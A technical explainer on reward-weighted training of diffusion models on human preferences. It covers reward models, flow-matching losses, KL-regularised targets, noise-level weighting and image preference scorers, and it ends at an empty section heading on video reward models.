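# Reward-weighted training of diffusion models on human preferences

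## Background on preference learning and diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video, text or robot actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of existing samples, which teaches it to imitate good and bad samples alike. Preference training then shifts the model toward outputs that people like better. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) says this is needed because a pretrained text-to-image model often produces pictures that are technically plausible but miss part of the prompt or the style the user wanted.

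Reward-weighted training is one of the simpler ways to train a diffusion model on human preferences. It keeps the ordinary pretraining loss but multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that increases with how much people like the sample. Understanding the method requires knowing where the rewards come from, what the pretraining loss measures, and why preference methods that work for language models can't be applied directly to diffusion models.

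### From human judgements to a reward model

Most preference data for images consist of choices between two images for the same prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such choices through a public web application. A user writes a prompt, looks at two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. In the team's tests, this format led to better engagement and better agreement between raters than showing four images or showing two without a tie option. The application had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users by the time of the paper.

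In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on screened annotators instead. Candidates had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and 9 to 19 annotators then judged each pair of images. These judgments, together with choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made for themselves, produced 1.17 million comparisons. Average agreement among annotators was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the predecessor dataset. For training, the team kept only annotated pairs with more than 95% confidence, which gives cleaner labels but excludes pairs where the preference was close.

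Good/bad labels are easier to think about. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed labellers three images from one prompt and asked whether each matched it. The prompts were simple, such as two green dogs in a city, so the criterion was fairly clear. Of 27,528 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, labellers marked 46.5% good and 48.5% bad and skipped the rest. The share of good images was 70.4% for prompts about colour and 34.4% for prompts about counting. Lee and colleagues expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended prompts, where "good" has no agreed meaning.

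Nobody can ask people about every image a model will ever produce, so the next step is to fit a reward model: a network r(x_0, c) that takes an image x_0 and a prompt c and returns one number. With good/bad labels this is ordinary regression, and Lee and colleagues minimised the squared difference between the network's output and a label of 1 or 0. Comparisons need a link between a score and a choice. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

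P(x_w preferred to x_l | c) = σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x_w is the preferred ("winning") image and x_l the rejected one. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that people choose the higher-scoring image 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), averaged over the collected pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Kirstain and colleagues handled ties by setting the target probability to one half for each image.

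The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 7 on one prompt and 5 on another is therefore no evidence that the first image is better. The formula also assumes that an image's quality doesn't depend on the image it is compared with. This assumption, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) makes explicit, allows a reward model to score a single image in isolation.

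The resulting scores are noisy. Kirstain and colleagues' scorer agreed with users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team who did not know what the user had in mind, so the result is weaker than the paper's word "superhuman" suggests. Ma and colleagues tried to account for the noise by having their network output a mean and a spread for each score, then averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the resulting score distributions.

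### How a diffusion model learns

Pretraining rests on a fixed procedure for spoiling a clean sample, the forward process. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used for Stable Diffusion 3, the training program draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape as the clean sample x_0, draws a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

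x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean sample and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between it moves along a straight line, and its velocity along that line is constant: ε − x_0. The network v_θ, with parameters θ, takes x_t, t and the prompt c as input and predicts this velocity. The denoising loss for one sample is its squared error:

L(θ; x_0, c) = E[ w(t) ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖² ]

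E averages over random draws of t and ε, and w(t) is a positive weight on each noise level, often 1. One training step adds noise to a finished image, runs the network once and compares the output with a known target, so computing the loss doesn't require generating an image.

Many combinations of x_0 and ε produce the same mixture x_t, so no network could predict the velocity exactly. Because the mean minimizes squared error, the trained network outputs the mean velocity of all the combinations that could have produced x_t, which is the velocity that sampling requires.

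Researchers call this version flow matching or rectified flow. Older diffusion models mix signal and noise in other proportions and usually predict ε, but the two approaches are closely related. Given a velocity v, the implied noise is x_t + (1 − t)v and the implied clean sample is x_t − t v, so a network that predicts one of the three quantities also gives the other two. Switching the target only changes w(t), because the squared error in velocity is the squared error in noise divided by (1 − t)². *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) explains that the two approaches give the same deterministic sampler when they use the same path from data to noise. Models trained by flow matching are also commonly called diffusion models; *ConceptAttention* (2025), for example, uses the term for Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.

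The weighting of noise levels matters in practice. The task is easy near t = 0 and t = 1, because the best answer there relies on a plain average of the noise or of the data, and harder in the middle. Esser and colleagues ranked 61 training formulations on image quality and match to the prompt. The best one drew t more often from the middle of the range and had an average rank of 1.54, while the same method with t drawn uniformly averaged 5.67. Drawing some values of t more often has the same effect as raising w(t) at those values.

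### Sampling and guidance

To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise x_1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0. This means solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx_t/dt = v_θ(x_t, t, c). In its simplest form, each step of size Δ is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

The starting noise fully determines the image. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) uses this pairing of loss and sampler, which has become standard.

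A sampler can also add fresh randomness on the way, which turns the equation into a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Write ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v_θ for the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, z for new Gaussian noise, and g_t for the amount of randomness at time t. One step is then

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ · ( v_θ + (g_t² / 2t) ε̂ ) + g_t √Δ · z

The additional term removes some extra old noise to compensate for the new noise. Setting g_t to zero gives back the ODE. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) proved that every such random process has a matching ODE with the same distribution of x_t at every t, so with a perfect network both samplers would generate the same distribution of images. But in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026)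 needed about 40 steps for the SDE and 10 for the ODE with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Most text-to-image systems add classifier-free guidance (CFG) on top. At every step the sampler runs the network twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference by a guidance scale s:

v_CFG = v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · ( v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) )

A guidance scale of 1 gives the plain conditional model, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. Users of the Pick-a-Pic application usually preferred images made at scale 9 to images made at scale 3. Guidance can also greatly improve scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, counts and colours in a prompt appear in the image. Choi and colleagues measured 0.24 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance and 0.63 with it. However, guidance doubles the number of network evaluations. It also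 complicates training, because guided images come from a sharper distribution than the one the unguided network describes, so a probability computed for the unguided network does not fit them.

### The goal the methods share

An obvious aim would be to maximise the average reward of the generated images. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, warn that the result might move too far from the pretrained model. It could also move into regions where the reward model has no human judgements to go on. The standard remedy is a penalty on distance from a reference model π_ref, normally the pretrained model itself. The fine-tuned model π should maximise

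E[ r(x_0, c) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the average is over images x_0 that π generates for the prompt c. The constant λ, the temperature, sets the price of moving away. Papers also write it as α or β.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(x_0 | c) − log π_ref(x_0 | c) over images from π. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) explains it in terms of how efficiently one can encode samples from π using π_ref as a reference. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when π generates something that π_ref never would. It is also asymmetric, so using it as a penalty strongly discourages images that would be very unlikely under π_ref, but only rather weakly discourages a loss of variety. For example, a model that stops producing half of what the reference produced, and keeps the other half in proportion, has a divergence of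 only log 2, about 0.69.

The best possible π has an exact formula, the reward-tilted distribution:

π*(x_0 | c) = π_ref(x_0 | c) · exp( r(x_0, c) / λ ) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, given in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), takes a single substitution. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = λ log π* − λ log π_ref + λ log Z(c). Putting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

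λ log Z(c) − λ · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) notes that a very large λ leaves the reference model unchanged, while a λ close to zero concentrates all probability on the highest-reward images that the reference model can produce. When the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, values of λ between these extremes can be interpreted in terms of preference odds. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and one reward point apart, λ = 1 makes the better one e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other, which is exactly the odds at which people prefer it. At λ = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Comparisons determine the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but this constant doesn't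 matter here because it cancels against Z(c).

### Why diffusion models have no ready log-probability

The formula for π* gives the target, and a training method still has to move the network toward it. Methods for language models do this by working with log π(x | c), the log-probability of a finished output. An autoregressive language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, supplies that number exactly:

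log π(x | c) = Σ_i log π( x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, c )

The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, so one pass over a finished text yields all the terms.

Under the SDE sampler, a diffusion model can reach the same image by many paths through noisy intermediate states, so the image's probability is an integral over all of them. No one can compute that integral for a realistic network, so practitioners use one of three substitutes.

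The cheapest is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved that the denoising loss, with a particular weight on each noise level, bounds the log-probability under the SDE sampler from below:

log π_θ(x_0 | c) ≥ −E[ w(t) ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0) ‖² ] + C

C does not depend on the network's parameters, and for the straight-line path the weight is w(t) = (1 − t)/t. A rough estimate of the bound requires one random t, one random ε and a single network pass. The bound needs only the finished image, so the image can come from any sampler. In tests by Choi and colleagues, however, estimates with w(t) = 1 trained stably and performed well, while estimates with the weight from the proof did not.

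The ODE offers a figure that is exact up to numerical error, as the 2020 paper by Song and colleagues showed. Since the ODE carries each starting noise to one image, it suffices to track how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way:

log π_θ(x_0 | c) = log p(x_1) + ∫ div v_θ(x_t, t, c) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

Here p is the Gaussian density of the starting noise, and the divergence div v_θ is the rate at which the flow expands the volume around x_t. Computing the divergence directly takes one backward pass through the network for each number in the sample, and a 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, which replaces these passes with a random projection that is correct on average. Even so, training on this quantity would mean solving the whole ODE at every optimisation step, which Song and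 colleagues (2021) consider potentially prohibitive for large models. They also show that the ODE and SDE samplers of an imperfect network can define different distributions, so the probability of an image can depend on the sampler.

The remaining substitute uses the log-probability of single denoising steps instead of that of the image. In the SDE sampler, x_{t−Δ} given x_t follows a Gaussian with a known mean m_θ and variance g_t²Δ, so its log-probability is exactly −‖x_{t−Δ} − m_θ‖² / (2 g_t²Δ) plus a constant. Adding these up over all steps gives the log-probability of one complete path from a given starting noise, not that of the final image. Choi and colleagues point out that the method requires storing the whole path and sampling with the slower SDE. With the ODE, the variance is zero, so the formula is undefined.

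Preference training methods for diffusion models fall into three families, which differ in how they work without the exact log-probability of a sample. Weighted regression, the approach of Lee and colleagues, multiplies the denoising loss on each sample by a non-negative weight that grows with reward. A policy gradient raises the estimated log-probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward, or to their advantage, which is the amount by which their reward exceeds the average for their prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, making the preferred sample more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model.

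## Deriving the reward-weighted denoising loss

Preference training should produce a model that matches the reward-tilted distribution π*, but we cannot sample from π* directly. The reward-weighted denoising loss instead uses samples from the pretrained model's distribution, π_ref, scored by a reward model.

### Three steps to the loss

Suppose for a moment that samples from π* were available. The natural way to fit a model π_θ to them would be maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that maximise

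E_{x_0 ~ π*}[ log π_θ(x_0 | c) ]

The second step replaces the unavailable samples. Since π* is π_ref multiplied by a known factor, an average over π* equals a weighted average over π_ref:

E_{x_0 ~ π*}[ log π_θ(x_0 | c) ] = E_{x_0 ~ π_ref}[ W(x_0, c) · log π_θ(x_0 | c) ], where W(x_0, c) = exp( r(x_0, c) / λ ) / Z(c)

The reward weight W averages 1 over the reference model's samples for a prompt. A sample with weight 3 counts as much as three samples with weight 1.

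The third step replaces the log-probability, which a diffusion model can't supply, with its lower bound, the ELBO. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a non-negative number preserves its direction, so

E_{x_0 ~ π_ref}[ W · log π_θ(x_0 | c) ] ≥ −E_{x_0 ~ π_ref}[ W · L(θ; x_0, c) ] + C

where L is the denoising loss with the ELBO's weight on each noise level. (A negative weight would reverse the inequality for that sample, so this argument doesn't cover negative weights.) Raising the right-hand side means minimising the reward-weighted denoising loss:

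L_RW(θ) = E_c E_{x_0 ~ π_ref}[ W(x_0, c) · L(θ; x_0, c) ]

Each training step is an ordinary pretraining step on a scored sample, with the squared error multiplied by the sample's weight. The reward model can be a black box, because the method doesn't use its gradient. The loss has no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is used only to generate the samples.

The normaliser Z(c) is unknown, but averaging exp(r/λ) over several samples for the same prompt gives an estimate. Leaving it out multiplies each prompt's loss by Z(c). This wouldn't change the optimum for a network that could fit every prompt perfectly, but a real network would use more of its capacity on prompts whose samples tend to score higher.

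Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call these methods reward-weighted regression (RWR) and credit Peters and Schaal (2007), who developed it for robot control. In their terms, the method of Lee and colleagues is a single round of RWR, and the general version alternates between sampling and training. Advantage-weighted regression (Peng and colleagues, 2019) exponentiates the advantage instead of the raw reward. If the advantage is the reward minus the prompt's average, the two methods give identical weights after normalisation, because subtracting the average multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same factor. If the advantage is also divided by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, the effective temperature varies from prompt to prompt.

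### Does the bound justify the method?

Black and colleagues object to the third step. They accept that weighting an exact log-likelihood in this way approximately maximises reward under a limit on KL divergence. But the denoising loss only bounds the log-likelihood, so they call the procedure "not theoretically justified" for diffusion models and say that it optimises the reward "very approximately".

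The objection is valid. The gap between the bound and the true log-probability can vary between samples and changes during training, so lowering the loss on a high-reward image might tighten the bound without making the image more likely. Most practitioners also don't weight noise levels as the ELBO does, so their loss may not even be a bound on the log-probability of the clean sample.

The reply is that one can justify the weighted loss without mentioning log-probabilities at all. Fix a noisy sample x_t, a time t and a prompt c. Many clean samples could have produced x_t, and each one implies a different target velocity, u = ε − x_0 = (x_t − x_0)/t. Write E[ · | x_t ] for the average over these clean samples, in proportion to how probable each is under the reference model given x_t. The part of the loss that concerns this x_t is then

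J(v) = E[ W(x_0, c) · ‖v − u‖² | x_t ]

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best prediction:

v*(x_t, t, c) = E[ W · u | x_t ] / E[ W | x_t ]

*GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula in Theorem D.2 for any weights whose average at x_t is positive, which is always true of exponential weights. The optimal network predicts a weighted average of the possible velocities, in which high-reward samples count for more.

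This weighted average is the velocity of the tilted distribution π*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean sample given x_t is proportional to its prior probability times the chance that the forward process turns it into x_t. The forward process is the same for both distributions, and only the prior changes, from π_ref to π_ref · W. So the weighted average over clean samples from the reference model equals a plain average over clean samples from π*, which is what the network would learn from ordinary pretraining on samples from π*.

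Ma, Gao and colleagues complete the proof by checking the continuity equation, which expresses the conservation of probability as samples flow from noise to data. Theorem 1 of *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) states the overall result. If the training samples come from a distribution q and the weight w is any non-negative function with a finite, positive average Z, the model learns the distribution w · q / Z. When q = π_ref and w = exp(r/λ), this distribution is π*.

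In the theorem, q is whatever distribution produced the training samples, and the weights can only shift probability among samples that q already produces. If a developer generates the training samples with classifier-free guidance, the model learns a tilted version of the guided distribution. Training on photographs or another model's images gives a tilted version of the distribution they came from.

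Uehara and colleagues instead work with single denoising steps. At each step, the optimal distribution over the next state is the reference model's distribution, tilted by the expected value of exp(r/λ) over the final samples that could follow. This expectation would be difficult to learn as a separate function, but they show that they can weight each step's log-probability by exp(r/λ) for one finished sample, because averaging over many samples supplies the expectation. Each step in their algorithm is Gaussian, so its log-probability is known exactly and no ELBO is needed. The resulting loss closely resembles the weighted denoising loss. This derivation is also approximate, because the ideal tilted step isn't exactly Gaussian unless the steps are very small.

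### What the reply assumes

The theorem concerns an ideal minimiser. For a closely related result, *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) assumes a finite, positive normaliser, a network expressive enough to represent the target velocity, and a loss averaged over the whole population instead of a finite sample. Training must also reach the minimum.

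The assumption about data is strong, because on a finite training set the exact minimiser of the weighted loss would reproduce the training images, each with a probability proportional to its weight. A useful model has to generalise from the weighted images to new ones, and no theorem about the minimiser explains how a network does that. In practice, developers rely on the pretrained starting point and stop training long before the network memorises the data.

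Black and colleagues are right that the ELBO alone doesn't justify the method, but "not theoretically justified" is too strong, because the method finds π* given ample data, enough capacity and exact minimisation. Whether real training comes close is an empirical question, and their experiments, which favour policy gradients, are relevant evidence.

A related family of methods needs one more approximation. Instead of multiplying the loss by a weight, these methods keep the loss unweighted and shift its target, so that the network regresses onto the old velocity plus a reward-dependent correction. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exact correction is

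v*(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) = E[ (W / E[ W | x_t ]) · (u − v_ref) | x_t ]

Here the program has to compute E[ W | x_t ], the average weight of the clean samples that could have produced this x_t. Weighted regression divides by this average automatically, as the formula for v* shows. With shifted targets, the usual substitute is the average weight over a group of samples for the prompt, which estimates Z(c). Li and colleagues prove that the substitution preserves the direction of the correction at every x_t but changes its length, by a factor that averages one. They also explain that a direct estimate of E[ W | x_t ] would fail because, in a high-dimensional space, the sample that generated x_t is the only plausible source for it among the few available. The estimate would therefore equal that sample's weight, and the correction would vanish.

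### A worked example

As a one-dimensional example of the theorem, suppose the reference model generates x_0 = +1 or x_0 = −1 with equal probability. The reward is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, and λ = 1, so the unnormalised weights are e ≈ 2.72 for +1 and 1 for −1. Suppose also that the noisy sample at t = 0.5 is x_t = 0.

Since x_t = 0.5 x_0 + 0.5 ε, at x_t = 0 a clean value of +1 requires ε = −1, and a clean value of −1 requires ε = +1. These noise values are equally likely, so x_t = 0 gives no information about which clean value produced it. Without weights, the best prediction of the clean value is their average, 0. The possible velocities are (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2 and (0 + 1)/0.5 = +2, which also average 0.

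With weights, the best prediction of the clean value becomes

(2.72 · 1 + 1 · (−1)) / (2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.46

and the velocity becomes

(2.72 · (−2) + 1 · 2) / (2.72 + 1) ≈ −0.92

The sampler subtracts the velocity, so a negative velocity moves the sample up, toward +1. Without weights, a sample at 0 would be on the boundary between the two outcomes. With weights, the point where the network predicts a clean value of 0 shifts from x_t = 0 to x_t = −0.25. More of the starting noise samples therefore end at +1, and an exact sampler would produce +1 about 73% of the time, matching the probability of +1 under π*.

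The same example shows the effect of the group average that Li and colleagues analyse. At x_t = 0.5, the clean value is likely to be +1, so the average weight there is about 2.51, compared with 1.86 overall. Dividing by the average at x_t gives the exact correction to the velocity, −0.29. Dividing by the overall average gives −0.39, which has the right sign but is 35% too large in magnitude.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

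Maximum likelihood has an equivalent description in terms of the KL divergence. The divergence from the target to the model is

KL( π* ‖ π_θ ) = E_{x_0 ~ π*}[ log π*(x_0 | c) ] − E_{x_0 ~ π*}[ log π_θ(x_0 | c) ]

The first term doesn't depend on θ, so maximising the likelihood of samples from π* minimises this divergence, called the forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target but minimises the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which averages over the model's own samples.

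Papers differ on which KL divergence they call forward and which they call reverse, so the order of the two distributions in the formula is a safer guide than the name. Li and colleagues call the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) a reverse KL, while Ma, Gao and colleagues call the same expression a forward KL. Both groups are describing how they construct the target, which is separate from how a network then fits it.

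Forward KL has a practical advantage for diffusion models. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) derives one training method from each direction. Forward KL leads to a weighted ELBO loss, which is easy to compute and can use samples from older versions of the model. Reverse KL requires the ratio of two probabilities for the same output, which a diffusion model can't compute exactly.

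If the network can represent π* exactly, both divergences reach zero at π* and the choice doesn't affect the ideal solution. If it can't, the two make different compromises. Consider a group of images that has probability a under the target and b under the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound on the forward KL:

KL( π* ‖ π_θ ) ≥ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

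As b approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, so forward KL strongly discourages a model from dropping any kind of image that the target contains. Researchers call this behaviour mode-covering.

*TMPO* (2026) contrasts this with reverse KL, where an outcome that the model never produces contributes zero. Dropping an outcome still raises the reverse KL, because its probability has to go to other outcomes, so the paper overstates the point when it concludes that a model can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". In the worked example, a model that always produces +1 has a reverse KL of log(1/0.73), or about 0.31, and an infinite forward KL. The penalty for dropping an outcome is therefore finite under reverse KL, and it can be quite small when the outcome is rare in the target.

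*TMPO* also derives a diversity guarantee. If the forward KL is below δ, the model's probability for each outcome is within √(δ/2) of the target's. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for both directions of the divergence, so reverse KL gives the same guarantee. Forward KL's advantage is that its penalty rises more steeply as the model's probability for an outcome approaches zero.

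Forward KL also has a weakness when the model cannot match the target. Suppose the target consists of two narrow peaks, with 73% of the probability near +1 and 27% near −1, and the model can only produce a single bell curve. The forward KL is lowest for a broad curve centred on 0.46, which puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the target has almost none. The reverse KL is lowest for a narrow curve at +1, which generates realistic values but never −1. A diffusion network is far more flexible than a bell curve, so the effect should be much milder. When the network lacks capacity, though, weighted regression would probably favour variety over quality, and reverse KL would probably favour quality over variety.

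Mode-covering also preserves only the variety in the target. In the worked example, π* almost never produces −1 at λ = 0.1, so a model that fits it perfectly loses nearly all of the reference model's variety, whichever divergence it minimised.

### Weighting the noise levels

In theory, the noise-level weight w(t) in the denoising loss doesn't affect the result. v* minimises the loss separately at every x_t and t, and multiplying the loss at one noise level by a positive number doesn't move its minimum. A network that could reach all these minima at once would therefore learn π* with any positive w(t). *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this invariance for any set of losses that share a minimiser.

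Real networks use the same parameters at every noise level, and their training stops early, so w(t) determines which errors they reduce first. The prediction target also sets w(t). The table gives the weight on the squared velocity error for the usual targets when t is drawn uniformly.

| Loss | w(t) | At t = 0.1 | At t = 0.9 | Average of bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
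| Clean sample | t² | 0.01 | 0.81 | Yes |
| Noise | (1 − t)² | 0.81 | 0.01 | No |
| ELBO | (1 − t)/t | 9 | 0.11 | Yes |

The last column relates to the objection about bounds. Ma, Shi and colleagues build on a result by Kingma and Gao (2023) that a weighted denoising loss is, apart from constants, an average of negative ELBOs for noisy samples if its weights meet a certain condition. On the straight-line path, the condition is that w(t) · t/(1 − t) never decreases as t rises. The velocity and clean-sample losses satisfy it if training leaves out the extreme ends of the time range, where the weights can become infinite. The noise loss doesn't, because the expression becomes t(1 − t), which falls after t = 0.5. So a developer who uses the plain velocity loss is still optimising a kind of likelihood bound, but for noisy versions of the data.

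The effect of the reward differs greatly between noise levels. Li and colleagues' analysis leads to a compact formula for the change in velocity:

v*(x_t, t, c) − v_ref(x_t, t, c) = −( t/(1 − t) ) · ∇ log E[ exp(r/λ) | x_t ]

The gradient is with respect to x_t, so the velocity changes only where a small change in the noisy sample alters the expected exponentiated reward. In the worked example, a noisy sample x_t = 0.9 at t = 0.1 almost certainly came from +1, and the weights leave the prediction essentially unchanged. At t = 0.9, the same x_t could easily have come from either value, and the weights move the predicted clean value from 0.11 to 0.54. The choice between +1 and −1 is made at high noise, which might help explain why the ELBO's own weight worked badly in the tests by Choi and colleagues. That weight emphasises low noise levels, where a reward for an image's overall content has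 little left to change.

Ma, Shi and colleagues tested the choice of w(t) by fine-tuning a small image generator pretrained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images. They used six rewards and weights proportional to powers of t, where a higher power puts more emphasis on high noise. One reward was the probability that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigned to "automobile". The average peak score was 0.39 with weight t², 0.85 with t⁶ and 0.86 with t⁸. Weights close to t² worked best when the reward was for matching the fine edge statistics of real images or for drawing a handwritten seven, which is not a CIFAR-10 category. For the handwritten seven, the average peak was 0.65 with t², 0.60 with t⁶ and 0.31 with the plain velocity loss.

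Changing the weight during training did better still on the three image rewards where the team tried it. Starting at t⁸ and moving to t² raised the average CLIP peak to 0.91. For the handwritten seven, starting at t⁶ and ending with the plain velocity loss reached 0.69, even though using the velocity loss from the start was the worst of these choices. The team suggests that the best weighting depends on how far the model's current behaviour is from what the reward favours. In their account, early training settles the overall content at high noise, and later training refines details at lower noise. Their gradient measurements fit this account but don't establish it as the cause.

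Multiplying the loss by w(t) and drawing some noise levels more often are equivalent on average, but the amount of noise in the gradient differs. In a matched comparison using the edge reward, drawing some noise levels more often gave a higher peak in 23 of 27 pairs of runs and tied in the other 4. The advantage was less consistent with a reward for cars with a red area, where the peak was higher in 13 pairs, tied in 5 and lower in 9.

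These experiments are only indirect evidence about reward-weighted regression, because they used a clipped policy-gradient objective in which the denoising loss stands in for the log-probability and bad samples received negative advantages. Each average covers three runs, and the team reported the best score on the same validation noise that it used to choose among settings. Its tests on a large text-to-image model had only one run per setting, although it called the variation between runs substantial. The best choice in those tests also depended on the reward. The clean-sample loss did best on GenEval, while the velocity loss and t³ reached nearly equal peaks on PickScore, the scorer trained on the Pick-a-Pic data. The results are good reason to retune w(t) when the reward changes, but they don't identify a single best choice for large models.

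## Turning preferences into weights

Reward-weighted training needs a non-negative weight for every training image. To compute it, a developer chooses a reward model and a function that converts the reward model's score into a weight. Most such functions have a temperature, and a bad setting can make training have almost no effect or make the diffusion model copy a single image per prompt.

### Reward models for images

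PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 are older scorers still in wide use. Each is a fine-tuned version of a fairly small network that relates images to text. Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore on CLIP, which turns the prompt and the image into vectors; the score is the vectors' inner product times a learned constant. Training on 583,747 choices took less than an hour on eight GPUs. The team noticed that PickScore often gives the more attractive image a higher score, sometimes even when the other image is more faithful to the prompt. ImageReward builds on a similar network called BLIP. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), who used it as a reward in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, describe its training data as 137,000 expert comparisons. HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, also builds on CLIP and was trained on 798,000 choices.

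Newer scorers start from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. For HPSv3, Ma, Shui and colleagues added a small scoring network to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. The larger model seems to matter more than the new data. The team trained different networks on the same comparisons and tested them on its own test set, HPDv3. CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion version reached 76.9%. HPSv2, a CLIP model trained on older data, reached 65.3% on the same test.

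*HPSv3++* (2026) extends HPSv3 with 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a more recent generator. Annotators judged faithfulness to the prompt separately from visual appeal. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, whereas many older datasets compare images from different ones. When a model trains on its own samples, the reward weights also depend on comparisons between images from a single generator.

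A vision-language model can also act as a judge that compares two images and explains its verdict. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*. It writes criteria suited to the prompt, picks a winner on each, and then an overall winner. The team first trained it to imitate GPT-5.2's assessments, and then to prefer assessments whose verdict matched the human one.

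The table shows how often each scorer agrees with human choices between two images, in per cent. Random guessing would give about 50.

| Reward model | Built on | Preference data | GenAI-Bench | MMRB2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | – | – | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices | 68.8 | 55.0 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 choices | 70.0 | 57.6 | 65.6 |
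| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | 70.9 | 58.5 | 76.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Qwen3-VL | 100,000 image and video pairs | 73.4 | 69.2 | – |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL | HPSv3's data plus 212,000 pairs | 76.3 | – | 86.7 |

On pairs from a single generator, HPSv3++ agreed with annotators 79.1% of the time about visual appeal and 88.1% about faithfulness to the prompt, compared with about 75% and 73% for HPSv3. These figures probably overstate both models' accuracy, because the team discarded every human label that both HPSv3 and a vision-language judge disagreed with. This removed about 29% of the labels for appeal and 34% for faithfulness. In a small direct test, twelve annotators compared images from two copies of Qwen-Image, each trained with one of the scorers, and preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time.

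A scorer's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show what a generator will learn from it. Wang and colleagues used a policy gradient to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards. Its GenEval score was 62.2 before training. The score fell to 58.8 with PickScore and 61.1 with HPSv3, and rose to 69.6 with UnifiedReward-Flex. GenEval tests counts and colours, so PickScore and HPSv3 are poor choices on their own for a developer who cares about those.

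### Reward models for video

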